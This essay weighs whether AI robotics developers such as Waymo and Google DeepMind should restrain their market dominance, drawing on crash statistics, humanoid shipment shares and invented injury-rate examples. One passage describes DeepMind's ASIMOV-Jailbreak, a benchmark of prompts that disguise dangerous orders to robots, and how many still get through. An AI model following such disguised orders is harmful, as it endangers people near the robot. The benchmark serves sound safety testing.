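# Should AI developers limit their own market dominance in safety-relevant robotics?

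## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Robots can injure the people around them, but well-made robots can also prevent injuries that people or worse machines would have caused. A driverless taxi, for example, could hit a pedestrian, but it also replaces a human driver who might have crashed. Factory arms, delivery carts and humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person) can likewise cause or prevent injuries. The AI that moves a new robot is now often the hardest part to develop, so AI developers have a large influence on how safe these machines are. These developers include Google DeepMind and Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project.

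If one such company gets far ahead of the others, should it take as much of the market as it can or hold back? The question is hard because the company best placed to prevent harm is also the one that gains most from dominating. Its safety arguments may be sincere, correct and profitable all at once, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much each of these explains why the company makes them.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued against relying purely on "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo had tried them, he said, and they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He also said that cameras, lidar and radar together see far better than a system missing any one of them. Tesla is relying on cameras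 and an end-to-end system. If Thirumalai is right, regulators who adopt Waymo's view will prevent crashes. They will also set a higher standard for newer rivals to meet and reward Waymo's fifteen years of testing, as the Axios reporter pointed out.

Few people have written on this exact question, and most of the arguments come from work on robotaxis, machine safety, competition, and races between AI developers.

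### The parts of a robot

Most robots at work today use little AI. The International Federation of Robotics counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). The research group Epoch AI notes that the large majority follow a script or a remote operator. The newer machines have a body and a learned control model, and careful makers add a separate safety layer.

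A robot's body is its motors, joints, sensors and battery. Its control model, which roboticists call a vision-language-action model, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. Developers often place a second model above it to plan. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes Google's planner as a high-level brain that breaks a task into steps and hands the movement over to whichever control model the robot has.

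The safety layer is much simpler. It measures force, speed or the distance to a person, and when a reading passes a limit it brakes the machine or cuts its power, whatever the control model has commanded. Engineers can test a rule like that almost exhaustively, which nobody can do with a large neural network. A bolted-down arm can stop where it is, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, which is one reason ISO, the international standards body, has worked on a separate standard for such machines.

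The learned part has improved quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the system of that name in November as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a humanoid in the trial took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

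That is an impressive figure for a humanoid on a live line, but still far short of what a factory needs. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. A success rate is also weak evidence about injuries. Most failures at Mercedes-Benz were probably misplaced or dropped brackets, and a robot that rarely fails could in principle do far more harm than one that fails often.

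Different companies often supply different parts. Google provides control models to Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, which build the robots' bodies. AGIBOT, a Shanghai humanoid maker, sells robots and is developing its own model. So a company can be far ahead in one part and average in another, and it can guard its control model closely while sharing the design of its emergency stop freely.

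### Protective and hazardous technology

A technology is *safety-relevant* if its design or its spread changes how often, or how badly, people get hurt. A safety-relevant technology is *protective* if it lowers harm when it replaces what is in use, such as a stop that triggers on contact with a person, or a robotaxi that crashes less than human drivers do, as Waymo's record suggests its cars do. It is *hazardous* if it raises harm when someone uses it carelessly or maliciously. A strong, general-purpose mobile robot is hazardous because a machine strong enough for heavy labour probably endangers the people near it, as a feature in the Hindustan Times observes.

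A robot control model can easily be both "protective" and "hazardous", because the first label describes what happens when the model replaces something else, and the second describes what happens when the wrong person, or a careless one, gets hold of it.

Infobae reports that in DeepMind's own evaluations, Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised the rate at which robots finished tasks safely by 33% when obstacles were nearby and by 43% when people were nearby. Replacing the older model with the new one in a robot that already works beside people should therefore reduce harm. But the new model's success rates are also 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the task, and a more skilled robot is more useful to someone who wants it to do damage.

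DeepMind evidently takes this seriously, because it released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public set of prompts that disguise dangerous orders as innocent ones, alongside the model. Infobae reports that the system now supervising the robot's decisions resisted 99.5% of them, against 82% for an earlier system. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% against 73.5%, also a large improvement. If the newer system's rate held across all 1,500 prompts, about 8 to 18 dangerous orders would still get through, and a person with bad intentions can keep trying.

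The hazard may also spread well beyond companies that think of themselves as robot makers. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that general-purpose AI agents may soon be able to control any physical robot and any internet-connected device.

Whether a technology counts as protective depends on what it replaces. The same humanoid robot might reduce injuries in a warehouse full of older, clumsier machines but increase them in a care home that had no robots before. Even in the care home, it might spare staff some back injuries, so the net effect is unclear. A company that is right about its product saving lives in one place can still be wrong to infer that it should be used everywhere, so the case for limiting its own dominance can differ by market.

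### A lead and a dominant position

A *lead* is the time or quality gap between the best company's technology and the next best. *Market dominance* is enough control of a market to set prices or terms without much fear of rivals. People tend to confuse the two, but either can exist without the other.

Waymo has a lead, having driven 200 million miles without a human driver. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. But Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, cites estimates by the data firm YipitData that robotaxis have only about 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, with Waymo's share reaching 19% at most. A passenger who dislikes Waymo's price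 can still call a human driver. Waymo looks far more powerful if the market is driverless rides alone than if it includes rides with human drivers, and competition lawyers can argue for years over which definition is right.

In humanoid robots, by contrast, very large market shares may not give anyone much control. Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global reported in China Daily's *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (2026). But individual companies' positions change quickly. The table compares Counterpoint Research's figures for the first half of the year, from *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), with its third-quarter figures, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

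| Maker | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT | over 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTECH | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Top five together | 86% | 85.0% |

AGIBOT lost about a third of its share almost at once, while UBTECH more than quadrupled its own, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. A company that can lose share that quickly has little freedom to dictate terms. The Chinese makers are dominant as a group, which matters to governments, but that is a separate issue from the choices of any one company.

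The totals behind these shares are uncertain. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and Smart Analytics Global 19,100, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped more than 30,000. The shares also combine very different machines. Over 60% of Counterpoint's first-half shipments went to entertainment, data collection and research, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. A robot dancing on a stage counts the same as one lifting loads on a loading dock, though a heavy machine is more likely to crush someone on the dock. The risk may be shifting toward members of the public, who have no safety training, since shops, theme parks and other public places supplied most of the third quarter's growth, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los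 robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026).

A company can also stay dominant and set terms years after its rivals' machines have caught up, if its customers have signed long contracts or its patents block the obvious alternatives. *Market capture* means turning a lead into lasting dominance, whether through scale, data, contracts, patents or influence over rules. Of these, robot makers talk most about data. William Shi, who heads AGIBOT's European operations, told the Hindustan Times that every robotics company is short of data, and that the more robots AGIBOT sells, the more data those robots gather.

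Companies can also lose a lead to an unexpected kind of competitor. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that was briefly the top-rated system on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised robotics models, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The model has to pause for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a broader test from November, in which nine language models drove a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and seven of the nine broke a dish that the researchers had told them was fragile.

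How well a language model can operate a robot depends greatly on how the two are connected. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. It would be unwise for a robotics company or its critics to assume that the company's current lead will last five years.

### Forms of restraint

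*Restraint* is a company's choice to deploy, sell or exclude rivals less than it profitably and lawfully could. Obeying a court order or a safety regulation does not count. Neither does declining to sell a product that would lose money. A company can restrain itself in at least these ways:

- It can cap its sales, either at a number of machines or at a share of the market.
- It can stage access, starting with a few supervised customers and widening only as evidence comes in.
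- It can license its patents on reasonable terms, or open them to everyone for free.
- It can share safety data, such as records of injuries and near misses, that rivals could learn from.
- It can refuse certain uses, for instance by declining to sell a strong mobile robot for crowd control.
- It can stay out of a market altogether, leaving home care, say, to others.

A cap on sales keeps some of the company's machines out of use, which is a loss if they are protective and perhaps a gain if they are hazardous. Opening the patents on a contact-detecting stop weakens the company's hold on the market but spreads the technology, because rivals can use it in their own robots. Whether the company should limit its dominance is therefore a separate question from whether it should limit the spread of its technology, and someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. Much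 of the disagreement over restraint probably arises because one person is picturing a sales cap and the other an open patent.

It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a company is restraining itself. Google DeepMind has given Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to partner companies, with no date for general access. In its earlier release, Google DeepMind (2026) made the planning model available to developers but limited the control models to early-access partners. This has the form of staged access, but a system that fails one time in 25 and runs on cloud servers, which adds delay, also gives its maker ordinary commercial reasons to wait. If the company is waiting only because that is more profitable, it is not showing restraint in the sense used here. The release of ASIMOV-Jailbreak is a somewhat clearer case of restraint, because rivals can use the test on their own robots and Google could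 have kept it private.

### An invented example: Company A

Real injury rates for competing robots are hard to compare, so this example uses invented companies and injury rates. Suppose a million general-purpose robots are in use, which is a fifth of the real stock of industrial robots. Company A made 60% of the million. Its robots cause 4 serious injuries per 10,000 machines a year, and its rivals' robots cause 20.

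| | Robots in use | Serious injuries per 10,000 robots a year | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 600,000 | 4 | 240 |
| Rivals | 400,000 | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10.4 | 1,040 |

The example assumes that all these robots do the same work in the same sorts of places, so that the gap between 4 and 20 comes from the technology. In reality, A might sell mainly to tidy warehouses and its rivals to farms and building sites, in which case A's machines could look five times safer without being any safer. The figure of 20 is also an average, so one rival could be nearly as careful as A and another much worse.

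Company A is ahead on the numbers, since its robots are safer than the next best and its market share is larger than that of any humanoid maker in Counterpoint's 2026 figures. Whether it is also dominant depends on how easily a customer with a hundred of its robots could replace them with another company's, and on what A does to make that harder.

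## The case for deploying widely when the robot is safer

The main argument against restraint has three premises:

1. The leader's robot hurts fewer people than what it replaces.
2. When the leader withholds a robot, something worse takes its place.
3. A company is answerable for harm that it could have prevented by selling.

If claims 1 and 2 are true, holding back leads to more deaths. The company is at fault for those deaths only if claim 3 is also true, and people who use the argument rarely state claim 3.

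Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, made a version of the argument in October 2025, when she told a conference, "It is imperative that we scale." She was discussing how Waymo balances raising money with eventually making a profit, but she also argued that scale would make roads safer (O'Kane, 2025, *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*).

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin makes a public health case for robotaxis. In an essay quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he compares them to a drug that does so well in a trial that the researchers stop early, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. Schneier thinks the essay sounds as if Waymo had paid for it. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that Slotkin denies taking money for his advocacy. It also covers an open letter he organised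 with the cardiologist Eric Topol, which asks governments to clear the way for driverless cars and to make every company report its safety data in a standard form.

The drug comparison works well for adding Waymos in Phoenix but less well for the first Waymos in a snowy city, because a trial shows what a drug does for patients like those who took part. The letter also addresses governments, and a doctor can want Boston to allow robotaxis without thinking it wrong for Waymo to choose to grow slowly.

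### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and counts them regardless of fault. It compares them with the crash rate for everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, which it calculates from police records and official estimates of miles driven, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because busier streets have more crashes, and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one in three injury crashes that drivers never report.

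| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction comes from a small number of crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about three, a gap still much too large to be luck. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, probably because a robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but can do little to keep the car behind from hitting it.

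The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports one by one and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same areas. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin, where the comparison rests on very few crashes.

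Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco on two benchmarks whose human crash rates differ about fivefold. Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and has 90% fewer on that benchmark. Teoh and colleagues estimate the human rate at only 1.27, because they use the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported crashes, but Waymo still has 76% fewer.

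Another criticism of the comparison, found in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that it sets Waymo's new, sensor-filled cars against an average fleet with many old ones, so the result mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance. Newer cars therefore seem to explain little of the gap, though the study is not independent because the reinsurer Swiss Re did it with Waymo.

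Another complaint is that Waymo's cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues analysed driverless crashes involving 64 Waymo cars, and 31 of those cars had nobody in them. Waymo has a good answer, which is that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off are down by the same 82%.

Some of Waymo's safety advantage may come from driving on slower streets. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Even with freeways excluded, the human data still include fast main roads.

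### Deaths

Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so average drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over the same distance. Waymo does worse on this comparison, but with numbers this small the difference shows almost nothing.

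Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that Waymo needs to drive about 2 billion miles before its record on deaths can be judged. More recently, in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, he put the figure at a billion. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths alone. At its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, it would reach a billion about three and a half years after June 2026, or sooner if it keeps growing.

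Until then, serious injuries are the best guide to deaths, though an imperfect one. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than similar crashes with human drivers because passengers won't wear seat belts. Five of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had an unbelted occupant.

### Trips that would have gone by bus or on foot

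All these rates are per mile, and robotaxis that are safer per mile can still increase total injuries if they add enough miles. They add miles when they carry passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and when they drive empty to the next pickup. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit.

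Waymo's effect on crashes depends on how many of its own miles replace human driving, so Waymo is mistaken when it replies that it would have to increase all driving by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. Suppose Waymo drives 100 miles, 50 of them with a passenger. At its published rate, those 100 miles produce as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. If half the passengers would otherwise have gone by car, Waymo has replaced 25 human-driven miles and causes 28% fewer injury crashes than those miles would have, rather than 82% fewer. If only a third would have, it has replaced about 17 miles and slightly increased injury crashes, even if total traffic in the city has barely changed.

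For serious crashes, 100 Waymo miles carry only about as much risk as 5 human-driven miles, so Waymo is much safer in both cases. The example also slightly understates Waymo's advantage, because human ride-hailing drivers drive without passengers too, and cars hit pedestrians.

San Francisco's injury totals are weak evidence either way on whether Waymo's cars reduce injuries. The New Republic reports 2,896 traffic injuries in the city in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while Waymo was expanding there. Waymo's own rates imply that its cars avoided about 500 injury crashes in the Bay Area up to June 2026, which should start to lower the city's total if most rides replace human driving. But those crashes would have been spread over several years, some would have happened outside the city, and about a third would never have been reported to the police.

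### Deploying early

In 2017 the policy research organisation RAND modelled a choice that developers then expected to face. According to Waymo's summary, the choice was between releasing driverless cars that crash only slightly less than people do and waiting years for much safer ones, and RAND found that early release prevented more harm.

Waymo never really faced that hard choice on city streets, because its improvement over human drivers was far from marginal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had.

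Other companies did worse. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the robotaxi dragged the victim 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. A result like RAND's holds only if early crashes do not end the deployment that is supposed to save lives later. When an interviewer asked whether the public would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, Mawakana said "I think that society will." Cruise's history is a reason to doubt that, at least when a company handles the aftermath badly. California's regulators fined Cruise for being less than truthful about the crash.

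### What takes the place of a withheld robot

Suppose Company A, from the invented example, cuts its share of the million robots from 60% to 30%, and its rivals fill the gap. Rivals' robots, which cause 20 serious injuries per 10,000 robots a year, then replace 300,000 of Company A's, which cause 4. Serious injuries rise by 480 a year, from 1,040 to 1,520.

But some customers would use people instead, and others would not do the job at all. The next table shows the change for different replacements. The rates for people are also invented. They include serious injuries to anyone while people do the work of 10,000 robots.

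| What replaces A's 300,000 robots | Serious injuries per 10,000 robots' worth of work | Change in serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| People doing dangerous work, such as demolition | 30 | +780 |
| Rivals' robots | 20 | +480 |
| People doing ordinary warehouse work | 10 | +180 |
| People doing light work, such as reception | 2 | −60 |
| Nothing | 0 | −120 |

Whether A's restraint does any harm depends on the job. Withholding a robot from demolition is much worse than withholding one from a reception desk, where, on these numbers and judging by safety alone, there should be no robot. If the cut left every customer to either buy from a rival or go without, injuries would increase as long as more than a fifth of them bought from a rival. That share is small, so premise 2 is probably right for most markets where customers badly want the work done.

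Today, a human driver usually replaces a Waymo that isn't available. If Waymo halved its driving and people drove all of those miles instead, its published rates imply about 20 more crashes a year with a serious injury or death. Riders might also go to Tesla or Zoox, but neither publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

The 480 extra injuries are a reason not to cap A's sales, but they don't count against every kind of restraint. If A cut its market share to 30% but also gave its rivals its contact-detecting stop, halving their injury rate to 10, total injuries would fall from 1,040 to 820. If A kept its 60% share and gave rivals the stop, the total would be 640. On safety alone, then, A should sell widely and give its rivals the stop.

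### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

If A makes the cut and 480 more people get hurt, its rivals' robots caused the extra injuries, and those rivals could have built safer machines. Most people judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it. They think pushing a man into a river is worse than not throwing him a rope. Premise 3 ignores this difference, so it is too strong as it stands.

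The difference cannot excuse everything, though. A's robots injure 240 people a year. If A supplied the whole market at the same injury rate, its robots would injure 400, but the total across all companies would fall from 1,040 to 400. If A cared only about the injuries its own robots caused, it would sell nothing, and the total would rise to 2,000.

A more plausible view is that failing to prevent harm is seriously wrong when prevention costs little. On this view, a developer that limits sales of its safer robot cannot cite cost as a defense, because the sales it gives up would have been profitable. It needs some other reason for holding back, such as the danger of one company controlling the market.

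But premise 3 would also make it wrong to charge prices that its supporters tend to accept. Suppose A could sell 700,000 robots at a low price, but sells 600,000 at a higher one because that earns more. It has left the work of 100,000 robots to its rivals, which on these numbers means 160 more serious injuries a year. If a company is answerable for the injuries that follow from a sales cap, it is answerable for those too. Zipper notes that Waymo charges more than human-driven ride-hailing in San Francisco. Waymo may need the money to expand, and a low price would not help if it had no spare cars. Still, people who call it imperative to scale rarely demand that companies sell at cost.

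How a company holds back also matters. If A declines new orders, it leaves people as they were. If it withdraws robots that a hospital already relies on, it removes a protection it had provided, which is closer to causing harm. If it uses a patent to keep a rival from fitting a contact-detecting stop, it blocks someone else from preventing injuries. Premise 3 is most convincing in the patent case, where it implies that a market leader should give up some of its control over the market.

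### Whether a safety lead survives growth

Fast growth could raise a company's injury rate, because the company has to train staff quickly, enter places it knows less well and keep changing its software. But if Company A grew from 60% to 90% of the market, total injuries would still fall as long as its rate stayed below about 9 per 10,000, more than twice its current rate of 4.

Waymo's average safety record has held up well as its mileage has grown. Its reduction in injury crashes was 80% at 7.1 million miles and 82% at 271 million. Its reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 85% at 56.7 million miles and 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and the latest figure is 95%. These figures are cumulative, so a recent decline in safety would take time to show. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the latest months may look safer than they were.

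Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because an update could make the cars much more dangerous overnight. This is easier for a large fleet. Over the 4 million miles Waymo drives in a week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo about 3, so Waymo could re-establish its record on injury crashes within a week or two. Serious crashes would take a month or two, and deaths far longer.

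Cars that are safer on average can still have a persistent fault, as Waymo's did with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers. The Austin school district then reported five more incidents that month. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December, but the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

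In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's recall had worked, because most of the violations came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one case in Austin, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

These incidents show that Waymo misjudged its own repair, but not that it is worse at this than human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. A larger fleet encounters such faults more often, which makes them easier to find. A fault that occurs once every 4 million miles happens about once a week at Waymo's present size, whereas a fleet of 100 cars might take most of a year to encounter it. School buses are easy to foresee, and Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, is harder on companies that expand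 aggressively without preparing for foreseeable situations, such as grass fires in California, than on those that run into something truly unforeseeable.

Freeways are a clearer case of a company expanding beyond its evidence. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from them, and Waymo suspended its freeway service everywhere, as CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* says the state cited an immediate danger to public safety, after cars near San Francisco entered work zones and tried to get around a police roadblock. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, so nobody outside Waymo could tell whether they were safer than human drivers there. The argument for deploying widely depends on that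 premise, so although it is strong on the city streets nearby, it did not yet apply to freeways.

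## What is wrong with one company dominating, even a careful one

The case for wide deployment assumes the leader has a good safety record. But once one company supplies most of the robots, people also depend on its prices and its next software update, and a good record so far doesn't guarantee fair prices or a safe update.

### How a lead becomes dominance

A robot developer pays for most of its software once and can then copy it into every machine, which favours companies with large fleets. Smith and Wansley point out in *Regulating Robotaxis* that each major US robotaxi company has already spent billions of dollars on engineering and testing. Suppose the development needed to stay competitive costs $3 billion a year. A company with 600,000 robots would have to recover $5,000 a year from each, while one with 100,000 would have to recover $30,000. The smaller company would have to charge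 more, lose money or spend less on development, and spending less could make its robots less safe.

The same pattern appears in the large general-purpose AI models behind systems such as ChatGPT. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that these models are expensive to train but cheap to run, so the market for the best ones tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expect fierce competition among less capable models.

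A robot control model has similar costs, but a robot's body does not, because each one needs its own motors and battery. Robotaxi companies also need maps, depots and remote staff in each new city. Smith and Wansley report that one company employed 1.5 operations workers per car in 2023. They also report that the Chinese company Baidu says it can build a robotaxi for under $30,000, while Waymo has said the equipment on one of its cars costs up to $100,000. A rival with somewhat worse software but cheaper cars could still undercut the leader.

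Data from deployed robots also helps the leader. When a robotaxi handles a situation badly, engineers can change the software, test the change in simulation and send it to every car. A larger fleet meets rare situations sooner, as Waymo's did with school buses. But OpenAI briefly topped a robot-control benchmark with a general language model, which suggests that a company can catch up without running a large fleet.

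Robotaxis have network effects too, meaning the service improves as more people use it. With more riders, the next pickup is closer, so cars drive fewer empty miles and riders wait less. A factory gains much less when another factory buys the same robot arm. Surgical robots are more like robotaxis. In *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, a US appeals court opinion, Koh (2026) notes that medical schools train surgeons on Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot and that hospitals need to offer such a robot to recruit surgeons.

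Contracts can then protect a lead that came from costs and data. Smith and Wansley imagine a new robotaxi company whose cars cover only part of a city. Riders who pay by the trip could use it for the trips it serves, but those who have already paid for a subscription with a company that covers the whole city would have little reason to try it. Smith and Wansley want the law to let subscribers cancel at any time and get back the unused part of their payment. A leading company could offer these terms voluntarily, which would weaken its hold on the market without taking any cars off the road.

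Smith and Wansley think cheaper sensors, open-source driving software or AI agents that shop around for rides could still keep the market open. But they consider a Waymo monopoly likely enough to prepare for.

### Higher prices and fewer robots

In most US cities Uber and Lyft are the only large ride-hailing companies, but a rider who dislikes their fares can still drive or take a bus. Smith and Wansley worry that robotaxis could put those alternatives out of business. They compare a rider without a car to a farmer with perishable crops and only one railroad nearby. The railroad can charge almost the full value of the crop because it knows the farmer has no other way to reach the market. The farmer pays because letting the crop rot would be worse, but a farmer who expects this will not plant the crop at all.

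A robotaxi company could infer which riders have no alternative from how often each one turns down a fare. It could then charge people who have sold their cars more than people who have kept them. Riders who expect this will keep driving their own cars, so fear of a monopoly could slow the replacement of human drivers that is supposed to justify the monopoly. Smith and Wansley propose that companies charge every rider the same fare for the same trip under the same demand, and report each fare to a regulator. Waymo could promise to do this now, but people deciding whether to sell their cars would have little reason to rely on a promise that it can withdraw.

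Monopoly prices would also keep some robots out of use. In the textbook case, where every robot costs the same to build and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist earns most by selling half as many robots as customers would buy at cost. Suppose that Company A is now the only maker and sells 500,000 robots, where customers would have bought a million at cost. At 4 serious injuries per 10,000 robots, A's machines cause 200 a year. If people do the work of the other 500,000 robots at the invented warehouse rate of 10, they add 500 injuries, and the total is 700. That is still fewer than the 1,040 in the original example, where A and its rivals shared the market. If the work is demolition, at a rate of 30, the total is 1,700.

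On these numbers, the monopoly is safer than the mixed market if people would suffer fewer than about 17 serious injuries doing the work of 10,000 robots. High prices, like a sales cap, do the most harm in dangerous jobs.

The leader can fairly reply that it can't sell at cost, because it has to recover what it spent on development, and that high fares attract competitors. Smith and Wansley concede that fixed costs and network effects could slow those competitors down, so they want regulators to have the power to set fares if necessary.

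A more difficult reply is that charging different riders different fares can be good for safety. A company that has to charge everyone the same fare loses the people who won't pay it, but one that can vary its fares can offer those people a lower one. Smith and Wansley accept that this increases the number of trips and might help poorer riders. Their rule of one fare for everyone could therefore leave some trips to human drivers, but it could also encourage more people to give up their cars. It is hard to know which effect is larger until robotaxis are cheap enough for many households to consider relying on them.

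### Fewer independent designs

Smith and Wansley also think that a monopoly would slow progress on safety. A company's managers will reject some good ideas, and engineers can take those ideas elsewhere only if there are other companies in the field. Competing companies may develop different ways of testing safety, such as separate driving simulators, which can expose errors in each other.

Their more unusual argument concerns redundancy, the engineering practice of adding a backup that does not fail for the same reasons as the main system. Two companies' driving systems might one day run in the same car. Suppose each system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. But if one miss in ten has a cause that affects both, such as heavy glare, both fail about once in 100,000 encounters,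 which is ten times better than one system alone but a thousand times worse than if the misses were unrelated.

One company could build both systems itself, and Smith and Wansley suggest this may be why some developers combine an end-to-end network with software that has separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning. But engineers who share training data and assumptions will probably overlook some of the same problems. The developer also has to decide what the car does when its two systems disagree, and braking whenever either one detects a pedestrian would cause more needless stops.

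Rivals would have to cooperate to build such a car. Smith and Wansley acknowledge the irony of defending competition because it might end with rivals merging their technologies. They reply that the aviation industry competed on safety for a time before it began cooperating.

Meanwhile, competition can lead to more injuries. In the original example, the rivals' 400,000 robots cause 640 more serious injuries a year than A's robots would in their place at A's present rate, or 6,400 over ten years. Suppose the competition eventually produces a design that halves A's rate, and that A would never have found it alone. With a million robots in use, the new design prevents 200 injuries a year, so it takes 32 years to prevent as many as the competition caused. With ten million robots, it takes about three years. Competition on safety is therefore much more likely to reduce total injuries early in a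 growing market than in one that has stopped growing.

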